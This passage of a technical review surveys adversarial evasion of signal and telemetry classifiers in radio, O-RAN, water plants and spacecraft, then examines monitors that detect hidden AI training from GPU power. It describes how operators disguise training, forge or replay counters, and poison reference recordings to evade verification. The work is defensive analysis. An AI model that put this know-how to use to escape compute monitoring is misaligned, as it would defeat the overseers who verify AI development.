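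Kim and colleagues call the second answer certified, but their test establishes only which label is most common, not a radius. Twenty agreeing copies support a pA of at least 0.86 at 95% confidence, for which the formula gives a radius of about 0.0011. This radius covers perturbations about 39 dB below the signal, judging from the signal sizes that Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler report for the same dataset.

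A certified radius is centered on the received signal, which already contains the attacker's perturbation. The classifier is guaranteed to give the original signal the same label only if the original lies within that radius.

### Certificates based on statistics

Belkhouja and Doppa wanted a certificate to match their attack, which limits changes in a series' mean, standard deviation and other summary statistics. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) describes their approach as combining randomised smoothing with statistical features, meant for perturbations that ordinary norms describe poorly.

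A perturbation within an L2 certificate of radius R can change the mean, the standard deviation or the root mean square of n readings by at most R/√n, which is 0.02 in the worked example. Shuffling the readings can produce a perturbation larger than R while leaving all three statistics unchanged, so a certificate stated in terms of these statistics must also restrict how the individual readings may change.

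### Changes outside the certificate

A small delay can take a signal far outside an L2 radius. Suppose the 256-sample signal is a steady tone with a period of 16 samples. Delaying it by one sample changes it by an L2 distance of about 6.2, nearly 20 times the certified radius of 0.32. Even a slow wave that completes one cycle over the whole recording changes by 0.39. A classifier may handle such delays correctly, but the certificate does not guarantee it.

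The Wasserstein distance can cover some changes in timing. It treats a series as a pile of material and measures how much of it must move and how far, so moving a spike one step counts as a smaller change than moving it ten. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) adapts an image certificate for this distance to single-channel series. The defender adds noise to the plan for moving the material instead of to the readings.

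Preprocessing can also weaken a guarantee, because a certificate applies to the array that receives the noise. If the defender adds noise to a spectrogram in decibels, the radius is in decibels too, and a tiny change to the waveform could exceed it in a nearly silent cell. Because the proof treats the classifier as a black box, the defender can instead add the noise to the raw samples and count the preprocessing as part of the classifier. The radius then applies to the waveform, but the classifier must still classify accurately after the preprocessing has transformed the noise.

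Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler see a more basic difficulty for radio because the defender has no meaningful upper limit for the attacker's power. A certificate that starts at 34 dB offers no protection against a perturbation at 10 dB, the strength Gazit and colleagues used to hide a drone.

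## Telemetry from networks, industrial plants and spacecraft, 2020 to 2026

Telemetry contains few values for an attacker to alter. One second of speech contains 16,000 samples, whereas a mobile network might report four measurements of a connection each second, and a water utility might record 43 readings every 15 minutes. If attacks grow stronger with longer inputs, as Goodfellow and colleagues predict from their linear argument, telemetry should be harder to attack than audio. Its readings also depend on one another. When a pump fills a tank, the flow, pressure and water level all change, so a false value for one can be inconsistent with the other two.

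An attacker can alter readings after the sensors have taken them, or change the process that the sensors measure. Altering readings requires access to a network link, a database or the device itself. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, 2026) demonstrated such access in NASA's NOS3 satellite simulator, where a compromised supplier component sent false telemetry from inside the simulated spacecraft. An attacker with this access can write any value but has to keep it consistent with the unaltered readings.

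Changing the process itself avoids that problem, because the sensors then report real conditions and their readings agree. But the attacker has much less control over the readings. Opening a valve changes several of them at once, by amounts that depend on the physics of the plant, and may use up water, energy or time. An operator who wants to disguise the work of its own graphics processors has an advantage over most attackers because it controls both the process and the readings. In tests on networks, plants and spacecraft, researchers have mostly altered the readings.

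### Interference detection in open mobile networks

The Open Radio Access Network, or O-RAN, is a design for mobile networks in which components from different suppliers work together and outside developers can supply control software. A controller collects telemetry from the base stations and stores it in a shared database. Small applications read the database and adjust the network, the fastest within 10 milliseconds to 1 second. A malicious application with write access can therefore change a record before another application reads it.

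In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN* (2024), Chiejina, Kim and colleagues built and attacked an application that detects jamming. One version classifies spectrograms of the signals that phones send to the base station. The other classifies four performance metrics: the ratio of signal to interference and noise, the data rate, the share of data blocks with errors, and the modulation and coding scheme, which sets how densely the phone packs data into the signal. Because both versions do the same job on the same test network, they can be compared more directly than usual.

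| | Spectrogram version | Metrics version |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 128 × 128 cells | 4 metrics × 15 time windows |
| Numbers per input | 16,384 | 60 |
| Parameters in the network | 163,922 | 6,546 |
| Accuracy without attack | 98% | 97.9% |
| Accuracy under attack, limit 0.1 | 0% | 3.7% |
| Accuracy under attack after distillation | 96% | 98.3% |

The attacker knew each network's parameters and used FGSM and a five-step PGD to hide the jammer. If the attack did only that, the networks would still classify unjammed signals correctly. An accuracy of 0% therefore means either that the researchers scored only jammed signals or that the attack also made the networks label unjammed signals as jammed.

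Chiejina and colleagues attribute the larger drop on spectrograms to their larger input size. Under the square-root rule from the linear argument, an attacker would have about 17 times as much advantage on 16,384 cells as on 60 metrics. The measured difference is far smaller, perhaps because a limit of 0.1 was more than enough against either network.

An attacker who rewrites the database also avoids the consistency problem, because nobody has to turn the stored spectrogram back into a signal. The altered spectrograms looked different even at a limit of 0.03, but a person has no time to inspect them when an application acts within a second. The four metrics are also related to one another. A base station normally chooses a more cautious coding scheme when the signal deteriorates, so a record with a poor signal, the fastest scheme and no errors would be suspicious. The attack did nothing to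 preserve such relations, and Chiejina and colleagues describe no separate check for them.

In a live test, a phone sent data for 180 seconds and a jammer transmitted during the second half. The base station adapted its coding scheme to the conditions if the application detected jamming, and otherwise used the fastest scheme. Both attacks lowered the data rate and increased errors. FGSM did slightly more damage than PGD, probably because PGD's extra steps made it slower to alter the newest record. Metrics leave an attacker less time than spectrograms do, since the loop from measurement to control took 56 milliseconds with metrics and 546 with spectrograms.

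Chiejina and colleagues then applied defensive distillation to both networks, which restored accuracy to nearly its original level at every limit they tried. Adversarial training helped the metrics network somewhat and the spectrogram network hardly at all. The distillation result needs further testing, because an attack that has almost no effect at any strength can be a sign of hidden gradients, and the researchers do not describe an attack adapted to the distilled networks.

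### Attacks by an application that sees only labels

Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, attacked the same interference classifier without access to its parameters. Their malicious application reads the stored inputs and the classifier's labels, and trains a surrogate on them. They argue that such an application could get past O-RAN's certificates and access rules because a supplier's code might contain hidden functions, or an operator might grant write access when read access is enough. Most controllers also do not monitor what an application does after installation.

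The attacks on the spectrogram version used five surrogates. The second column shows how often each surrogate agreed with the target, and the others show the target's accuracy under attack.

| Surrogate | Agreement with target | FGSM, limit 0.1 | Universal, limit 0.1 | FGSM, limit 0.5 | Universal, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as target | 98.9% | 22% | 90% | 2% | 36% |
| DenseNet | 99.6% | 87% | 99% | 22% | 37% |
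| ResNet | 98.8% | 71% | 96% | 26% | 76% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 90% | 97% | 38% | 60% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 97% | 99% | 47% | 72% |

At a perturbation limit of 0.1, attacks built on surrogates of a different design from the target left accuracy at 71% or more, whereas the white-box attack reduced it to 0%. Gajjar and colleagues nonetheless describe their attack as comparable to the white-box one. A surrogate that copied the target's labels well did not always produce a strong attack. ResNet agreed with the target far more often than MobileNet did, but its universal perturbation did less damage at a limit of 0.5. This fits the theory of Demontis and colleagues, in which transfer depends on the models' gradients.

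The universal perturbations are stronger than they appear in the table, because they used less of the permitted change. At a limit of 0.5, they changed the spectrogram by an average of 0.12 to 0.17, compared with 0.40 to 0.43 for FGSM. An attacker can also compute a universal perturbation in advance and add it to each new record, which avoids the delay of FGSM. Computing an FGSM perturbation took 1.4 seconds on MobileNet, so 64.5% of spectrograms reached the classifier unaltered. On DenseNet it took 4 seconds, and 87.5% were unaltered. In the live network, MobileNet's universal perturbation hid the jamming and lowered the data rate, while its FGSM perturbations often came too late.

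Slower telemetry gives the attacker more time. Gajjar and colleagues also attacked an application that saves power by switching off cells when few people use them. It takes as input the shares of radio capacity in use in a group of cells, and was trained on data from a real city network at 15-minute intervals. Targeted universal perturbations from four unfamiliar surrogates produced the attacker's chosen decision in 32% to 69% of attempts when the perturbation limit was 0.5, but in only 1% to 15% when it was 0.1. In an emulated network, switching off two of six extra cells at a busy hour caused a sudden drop in the data rate.

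A limit of 0.5 is very large for such readings. If inputs range from 0 to 1, the attacker could report a cell at 80% of capacity as at 30%. The cell's data rate and number of users might expose the false reading, unless the attacker altered those as well.

### Why the ranking of the defences reversed

Gajjar and colleagues repeated the attack on distilled and adversarially trained versions of the interference classifier. They counted an attack as successful when it lowered accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing, and measured how large a perturbation this required. Their measure, the average perturbation distance, behaves like an average change per cell, although the formula they give is for the L2 norm.

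Distillation raised the distance required for the attack to succeed by only 0.05, while adversarial training raised it by 0.16, to 0.35. These figures imply a required distance of about 0.19 without a defence and 0.24 with distillation. The attacker therefore had to strengthen the perturbation by about 2 dB against distillation and about 5 dB against adversarial training. Results on the power-saving application were similar, except that distillation gave better protection against small perturbations.

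Distillation had beaten adversarial training in the earlier study. One likely reason for the reversal is that distillation can hide the target's gradient, but Gajjar and colleagues' attack used the gradient of a surrogate trained on the target's labels. Testing a distilled network only with attacks that use its own gradient may therefore measure how well the gradient is hidden rather than how well the network resists attack.

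For adversarial training, Chiejina and colleagues used perturbations of a single size, 0.02, while Gajjar and colleagues used seven sizes from 0.02 to 0.5. Gajjar and colleagues also computed the perturbations on the attacker's own surrogate, which a real defender would not have, and this probably made adversarial training look more effective than it would be in practice.

The findings conflict less than the reversal suggests, because the perturbations differ greatly in size. Chiejina and colleagues tested perturbations only up to 0.1, and at that limit most of the black-box attacks did little harm even to the undefended classifier. Gajjar and colleagues needed perturbations more than twice as large to defeat distillation. Neither team reports attacking a distilled network's logits, so it is still unknown how well such a network resists a fully informed attacker.

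### Detectors based on reconstruction error

A waterworks has plenty of records of normal operation but few of attacks, so many detectors learn only what is normal. An autoencoder, for example, reconstructs unfamiliar readings badly. For readings x₁ to xₙ and their reconstructions x̂₁ to x̂ₙ, the detector computes

e = (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

and raises an alarm if the average of e over a recent period exceeds a threshold.

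Erba, Taormina and colleagues studied an attacker who first manipulates the plant, for instance by switching a pump, and then alters the readings to hide the effect (*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, 2019). This attacker has to lower the detector's reconstruction error, whereas FGSM and PGD normally raise a model's loss.

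Suppose that three sensors normally show the same scaled value, that the detector reconstructs each reading as the average of all three, and that the alarm threshold is 0.005. Today's normal value is 0.5. An attack on the plant raises the first reading to 0.7, which gives an error of 0.009 and triggers an alarm. If an attacker who controls the first sensor replays yesterday's normal reading of 0.2, the error rises to 0.020 because 0.2 doesn't match today's other readings. Reporting 0.5 instead would reduce the error to zero.

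Erba and colleagues compared replay with two attacks that take the other sensors into account. Their white-box attacker repeatedly finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error and tries other values from its normal range, until the total error falls below the threshold or the attacker reaches its limit on attempts. Their black-box attacker records normal traffic, trains a separate autoencoder on it, and sends that network's output in place of the real readings. The attacker must first round the output for any reading that can only be "on" or "off".

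### Control of only some sensors

The attacks targeted detectors for a simulated water network with 43 readings every 15 minutes and a real water test plant in Singapore with 82 readings every second. The table shows recall, the share of manipulated time steps that the detector flagged. In the lower rows, the attacker can alter only the sensors attached to one of the plant's controllers.

| Sensors altered | Attack | Recall, simulated network | Recall, test plant |
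|---|---|---|---|
| None | No concealment | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All | Replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All | White-box | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All | Black-box | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One controller's | Replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| One controller's | White-box | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One controller's | Black-box | 0.34 | 0.36 |

An attacker who controls every sensor has little need for machine learning, because they can replay a complete recording of normal operation, in which the sensor readings agree with one another. Replay was the most effective attack on the simulated network and worked as well as any other attack on the test plant.

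When an attacker controls only some of the sensors, replaying their earlier readings can raise more alarms, because the replayed values may not fit those from the other sensors. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay increases the number of alarms unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings. That describes one set of tests on the simulated network, where recall stayed above its original level until the attacker replayed about 40 of the 43 readings. It doesn't hold generally, since replaying one controller's sensors lowered recall on both the simulated network and the test plant, though only slightly on the plant.

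An attacker who respects the relations needs to alter only a few sensor readings. The white-box attacker reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering 4 of the test plant's 82 readings. This is partly because the detector compares the average error with a threshold. If a manipulation causes large errors in only a few readings, correcting those readings may bring the average below the threshold, even if others still have small errors.

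Sensors outside the attacker's control do limit evasion. In the three-sensor example, suppose that the attack on the plant also raises the second reading to 0.7, while the third stays at 0.5 and the attacker can still alter only the first. Setting the first reading to 0.6 gives the lowest error, 0.0067, which is still above the threshold, so no value of the first reading can hide the disagreement between the other two.

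However, anyone who listens to the plant's traffic can learn these relations from normal operation, as the detector does. The black-box attacker needed to know only the detector's general type. Even when limited to seeing and altering one controller's sensors, this attacker reduced recall to 0.39 on the simulated network and 0.45 on the test plant. The black-box attack also worked on a recurrent detector and a convolutional one.

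A check based on physics might be harder to satisfy than a learned one. Over a short time Δt, the water level h in a tank with straight walls obeys

A · Δh = (inflow − outflow) · Δt,

where A is the tank's floor area. An attacker who falsifies the level also has to falsify a flow, and the water leaving one tank has to arrive somewhere else. The attacks by Erba and colleagues satisfied the autoencoder's approximation of such rules and did not have to satisfy the rules exactly. Authenticating every sensor's signal would stop alterations on the network, but many plants use old devices that don't support it, and it would not stop someone who tampers with the sensor itself.

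Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live in the test plant. It caught four of five manipulations when they were unconcealed, but none when they were concealed. The black-box attack took about 5 milliseconds per reading, far less than the 10 seconds between measurements. But they simulated the changes to the sensor values and assumed control of all the sensors, so the trial shows that the attack is fast enough but doesn't show that it would work in a working plant if the attacker controlled only some of the sensors.

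### Altered plant data used for training

Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training does not apply to a detector that learns only from normal data, because the defender has no examples of attacks. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, tried to supply such examples for a water-treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators. They used the Jacobian saliency map attack, which changes a few inputs at a time. For each input i, it computes

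aᵢ = ∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ and bᵢ = Σ over k ≠ t of ∂Fₖ/∂xᵢ,

where Fₜ is the score for the desired class t and Fₖ is the score for class k. If raising the input would increase the desired score and lower the others, the input gets a saliency of aᵢ · |bᵢ|. Otherwise it gets 0. The attack changes the input with the highest saliency and repeats until the label changes. In principle this suits an attacker with few sensors, but the method picks the most influential inputs, which may not be the ones an attacker can reach.

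Mustafa and colleagues added 112,480 altered records to 410,400 normal ones, trained three tree-based classifiers on the combined records, and tested them on a recording that included 36 attacks. The best classifier had an accuracy of 95% and detected 34,060 of the 53,900 attack records (63%) without false alarms. Only 12% of the test records came from attacks, so a random forest that labelled every record as normal had an accuracy of 88%.

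Even the 63% is probably optimistic, because the researchers made the altered training records from the same attack recording they used for the test, although they describe the attacks as unseen. They also write that adversarial samples greatly reduced detection, but they report results only for unaltered attack records. The study is therefore evidence about a way to create training data, but it does not show whether an attacker could evade the resulting classifiers.

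### Spacecraft telemetry

Spacecraft operators use anomaly detectors to find faults in thousands of channels, such as temperatures, currents and wheel speeds. The benchmarks published in 2026 measure how well detectors find ordinary anomalies and how much computation they need. In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) compared five methods on European Space Agency data from two missions, lasting 84 and 21 months. They scored whole events instead of single readings. They gave precision, the share of alarms that are correct, more weight than recall because engineers have to investigate every alarm.

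Results were uneven even without an attacker. Using all channels of the longer mission, the best network found 63% of events, and 83% of its alarms were correct. On the shorter mission, the best network found 69% of events, but only 24% of its alarms were correct. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) studies how to shrink detectors enough to run on spacecraft hardware.

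In *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2026) altered telemetry to imitate faults. They trained an autoencoder on 16 channels from four reaction wheels, which turn a satellite by spinning, and then added noise, offsets, spikes and other disturbances. The detector's AUC was at least 0.97 for every type of disturbance, but the disturbances were as strong as the signal, and the researchers had not optimised them to escape detection.

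Security research on spacecraft has mostly covered attacks other than evasion of telemetry classifiers. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) reports on a European Space Agency competition about backdoors in forecasting models. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (2024) describes poisoning a navigation model and evading an onboard vision system, and *SATversary* (2025) covers attacks on classifiers that identify satellites by their radio fingerprints.

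*Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) applied two evasion attacks, FGSM and PGD, to telemetry from the South Korean satellite KOMPSAT-5, NASA's SMAP satellite and the Mars rover Curiosity. The NASA data came from the expert-labelled collection that *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (2018) made public. The attacker could change every reading by up to a tenth of its channel's standard deviation.

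The F1 score combines precision and recall, with 1 as the best possible value. PGD lowered the F1 score of a detector that models relations between channels from 0.950 to 0.687 on the rover data and from 0.894 to 0.775 on the SMAP data. Perturbations computed on a simpler surrogate model were almost as effective, lowering F1 to 0.727 and 0.815, respectively. Modeling relations between channels evidently did not protect this detector, although the attacker could alter every channel.

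The KOMPSAT-5 detector, which was in operational use at the Korea Aerospace Research Institute, predicts the next readings and raises an alarm when the prediction error is too large. Across the satellite's ten subsystems, PGD multiplied this error by 5 to 42, so the detector treated everything as an anomaly. Tariq and colleagues report an F1 of 0.50 for each subsystem under attack, which is hard to reconcile with constant alarms. Only 1% of the data were anomalous, so the usual formula would give about 0.02. The prediction errors are clearer evidence. The detector's developers reproduced the attack on the deployed system, which was offline at publication while they looked for a defence.

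These attacks mainly caused false alarms. Tariq and colleagues also list hiding a real anomaly among the attacker's goals, but they used untargeted attacks, which raise the prediction error and push the detector towards an alarm. Hiding a fault requires lowering the error, as Erba and colleagues did in the water plants. No published test appears to show an attacker hiding a real spacecraft fault from a neural detector, whether the attacker controls some channels or all of them.

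## Telemetry classifiers that detect AI training, 2022 to 2026

A datacentre operator chooses what its chips compute and often controls the readings they report. Several proposals for agreements on AI would have an outside verifier monitor the operator, which could freely run existing models but would have to report, limit or stop large training runs. From October 2023 to January 2025, a United States order required such reports for training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations.

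A register of chips can't enforce a limit on training, because the same chip can train a model or run one. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) separates finding undeclared chips from checking what declared chips do. Telemetry classifiers could help with the second task.

### Why training shows up in a power trace

Inference, or running a trained model, takes only a forward pass from input to output. Training adds a backward pass, which computes gradients, and an optimizer update, which changes the parameters. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less current. When many chips train one model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging gradients, so their power draw rises and falls regularly, roughly once a second.

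A meter can record these patterns without access to code, model weights or data. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) therefore calls its once-a-second readings privacy-preserving. Faster sensors may reveal more. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites attacks that recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical emissions.

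Total energy is a weaker clue to training than the pattern of energy use over time. Rahman and Tajdari argue that training takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text, because the backward pass needs twice the computation of the forward pass. But a meter doesn't measure the amount of text, and inference on three times as much text would use about the same energy.

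Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation could be consistent with a machine's power trace. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the machine's capacity, measured in the number format of the declared work. The figure can exceed 1 because chips run some formats faster than others. Extra checks, such as re-running the declared work, reduced it to 0.059 times capacity in the best case. MIRI, in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, also proposes recomputing random samples of an operator's records.

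### Recognizing work that nobody hides

In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) recorded 3,430 training jobs on a university cluster to help operators run their computers more efficiently. The task was to identify which of 26 types of neural network each job was training, using one minute of readings from seven sensors on each graphics processor (GPU), including power, temperature and memory use.

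The best classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no tests on the input. It reached 93.0% accuracy using 28 numbers per recording that described how the seven sensors varied together. A recurrent neural network given the full series reached 92.1%. Both did worse on the first minute of a job, probably because most jobs begin by loading data similarly.

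These results showed that telemetry carries detailed information about a computation. But every job was a training job, so the results did not show that a classifier can separate training from inference. Nobody had tried to mislead the classifier, either.

### Three detectors for operators who hide training

In 2026, three studies tested detectors against operators who tried to disguise AI training. The operators altered how the training ran so that its readings would look more like those of permitted work.

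Rahman and Tajdari read nine counters built into NVIDIA GPUs once a second. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models and trained a random forest on 166 features of each time window, such as the average power and how regularly it repeats. With 30-second windows, overall accuracy was 98.2%. The false-alarm rate was 3.1%, so a chip doing only permitted work would trigger about 88 false alarms a day.

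They then alternated between inventing disguises and retraining the detector over five rounds, covering 20 families of disguise. To test a family as if it were new, they left it out of training. Average detection was 95.2% for the 18 families designed without knowledge of the detector's internals. The lowest detection rates matter more than the average because an operator would choose the best disguise. The lowest rate among these 18 families was 59%, and the lowest overall was 43%, for a disguise designed with knowledge of the detector.

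Even the 43% may be too favourable to the defender, because Rahman and Tajdari measured it after retraining the detector on a related family. Detection fell as low as 6% when the detector was the version the evader had studied. They call an evader with this much knowledge a "disaster scenario". A 2026 forum post, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, replies that it is the normal case, since rival states would both insist on inspecting the detector. If so, each retrained version would be open to study too, and the 6% would be the more relevant figure.

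Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU and sampled it ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. They trained one random forest to distinguish AI from other work and another to distinguish training from inference. Together, the two classifiers were 97% accurate on language models excluded from their training data.

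Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of four disguises. When they left one disguise out of the detector's training, it caught at least 99% of that disguise's recordings for three of the four, and 48% to 88% for the fourth. Adding a rule that checks for the dip in current during an optimizer update raised the fourth disguise's detection rate to at least 98%. But they designed the rule for this disguise after seeing it evade the detector, so the higher rate does not show how well the detector would catch an unfamiliar disguise.

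Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, left training out of the detector's examples altogether. The operator declares what the GPU will do, and the detector flags anything else. It is an isolation forest, which cuts the data at random, one feature at a time, until each recording stands alone. Unusual recordings need fewer cuts. If a window needs h cuts on average, and c is the number to expect for a sample of that size, its score is

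2^(−h/c).

Kimpson set the threshold at 0.629, the 95th percentile of scores in a separate set of declared windows. A window reaches this threshold if it needs only about two thirds of the expected number of cuts.

The declared work was generating text, reading prompts and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained prohibited training, whether or not the training was disguised. As a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Most of that time was idle, and less than half an hour was text generation. There were no false alarms during text generation, but the sample is too short to rule out a true rate of up to six an hour.

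| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Nine built-in counters | External current probe | External current probe |
| Readings per second | 1 | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Hardware | Nine GPU models, up to 8 GPUs together | One GPU | One GPU |
| Detector's examples | Training, inference, other work, disguises | Training, inference, other work, disguises | Declared work only |
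| Detection of unseen disguises | 95.2% on average, 43% for the hardest | At least 99% for three, 48% to 88% for the fourth | At least 99.9% |

Kimpson's detection rate is the highest, but it comes from an easier test. No operator adapted to the detector, and the recordings did not include the type of disguise that had worked best in the other two studies. Even so, one hidden training run had a window that scored 0.658, only 0.029 above the threshold, so a modest change in the computation might have let it evade detection.

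A detector can also fail on new kinds of honest work. Kimpson used new recordings from the same type of GPU to test two detectors that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. One labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The other made that mistake on only 2.4% of windows but missed one hidden training run completely. The recordings differed in model size and sampling rate, so the test does not show which method is better. However, a verifier could not have predicted either failure from the published accuracy.

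### Paying for a disguise

All three detectors are built from decision trees rather than neural networks, so they have no gradient for FGSM and PGD to use. The lack of a gradient alone gives little protection, because Rahman and Tajdari's best-informed evader succeeded without one.

A more important difference from most earlier attacks is that the evader cannot add an arbitrary δ to the trace. If w is the program that the operator runs, T(w) the trace it produces and f the detector, the operator's problem is to

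minimise cost(w), subject to f(T(w)) = "permitted" and w still training the model.

This resembles the minimum-distortion problem of Szegedy and colleagues, except that the attacker minimizes the cost of the computation instead of the size of δ. The attacker can use only traces that a real program can produce, much as an attacker with a loudspeaker can use only spectrograms that belong to a waveform. Adaptive attacks remain the proper test, but they should report the cost of evasion as well as the success rate.

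Gargiulo and Kulp measured how much disguising a training run slows it down. Their four disguises reduced training speed by between 28% and 69%, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A disguise can also waste computation without slowing it, which a measure of speed would miss. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports one such disguise, which made the model learn less from each piece of text. In small-scale training, two versions of it needed 93% and 267% more computation to reach the same loss. The version that needed 93% more was harder to detect than the other.

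Doubling the cost of a large training run could be prohibitive for a company racing its competitors, but the forum post points out that an actor with other motives may be willing to pay and wait.

### Who controls the sensor

The argument about cost fails for an operator that can falsify the readings, because it can train at full speed and report something else. With control of all nine counters, the operator could replay a recording of real inference, as an attacker who controlled every sensor in the simulated water network could replay normal operation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that software with enough privileges can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs.

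Rahman and Tajdari's results therefore hold only if the operator cannot tamper with the counters. Rahman and Tajdari call for a protected path for reading the counters, signed messages to the verifier and a check that the monitoring software is genuine when the operator owns the hardware. Tampering is less of a problem for a cloud provider that monitors its customers, because a customer does not control the host computer. Monfared and colleagues instead send the GPU timed tasks, which it should finish late if it is busy with other work. They regard the delays as indications rather than proof.

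An external probe that belongs to the verifier does not depend on the operator's software, but the verifier needs access to the building and must protect the probe from tampering. The probe can also reveal work that the counters miss. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the power reported by the GPU with the power measured at the wall socket. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during some of the disguises, which kept the main processor busy.

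### Who controls the reference recordings

Kimpson's method requires the verifier to make genuine recordings of the declared work on the operator's own chips. One set of recordings trains the detector, and another determines its threshold. Mistakes in these sets caused two kinds of failure.

A verifier would soon notice some gaps in the data. For example, when both sets lacked idle time, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle.

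Other failures produced no false alarms. When the training set contained only text generation and idle time was added to the threshold set, the idle windows scored high enough to raise the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786. The monitor then missed all 188 hidden episodes. An operator could deliberately cause a similar failure, known as a poisoning attack, by training a model during the recordings. Adding 18 windows of model training to a threshold set of 340 completely hid one of the disguised runs. Those 18 windows make up 5% of the enlarged set, the share that the threshold rule allows to score above the threshold.

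A verifier can test the monitor by running known training on the chip. This test would have exposed the failure caused by idle time, since in that case the monitor flagged only 0.17% of training windows. It would not have exposed the poisoned threshold, because the monitor still caught more than 99% of undisguised training. The test has to resemble the training an operator might hide, so even a detector fitted only to permitted work must be tested on examples of disguised training.

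The verifier also has to supervise the recordings over several days. In a small test, references made from about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

### From one chip to a cluster

Large training runs use thousands of chips, but Rahman and Tajdari tested at most eight GPUs in one machine, and the two probe studies used one GPU each. Kimpson's model had only 168 million parameters. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training on several GPUs, and they expect larger runs to be even easier to detect because the chips must communicate. But they tested only four families of disguise on several GPUs, and none was designed by someone who had studied the detector.

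The evidence for whole datacentres comes from simulation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham compute a spectrogram of the building's power draw and look for the periodic pattern of training, which appears as a line that drifts slowly in frequency. With a meter that takes at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs in five minutes, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute windows.

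A long run gives the verifier many chances, so they combined the windows. Let p be the share of honest windows that score at least as high as the current one. Each window multiplies a running total by

1 / (2√p),

and the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 1,000. A score in the top 0.25% of honest windows multiplies the total by 10, and the lowest possible score halves it. Honest work multiplies it by 1 on average, so if the windows are independent, the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. After a simulated day, the test had caught 87% of the runs that used the best disguise. Most of the others would have escaped however long the verifier watched.

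A real datacentre may differ from the simulation in ways that affect detection. Permitted work can also be periodic, for instance when a machine processes a large batch of documents, and an agreement might allow small training runs that produce the same kind of line. Equipment that smooths the power draw to protect the electricity grid could remove the line, in which case the verifier would need a meter closer to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of inference on how serving software schedules its work but have not checked it against measured power. They plan to record training on many GPUs with an external meter but do not yet have the hardware.
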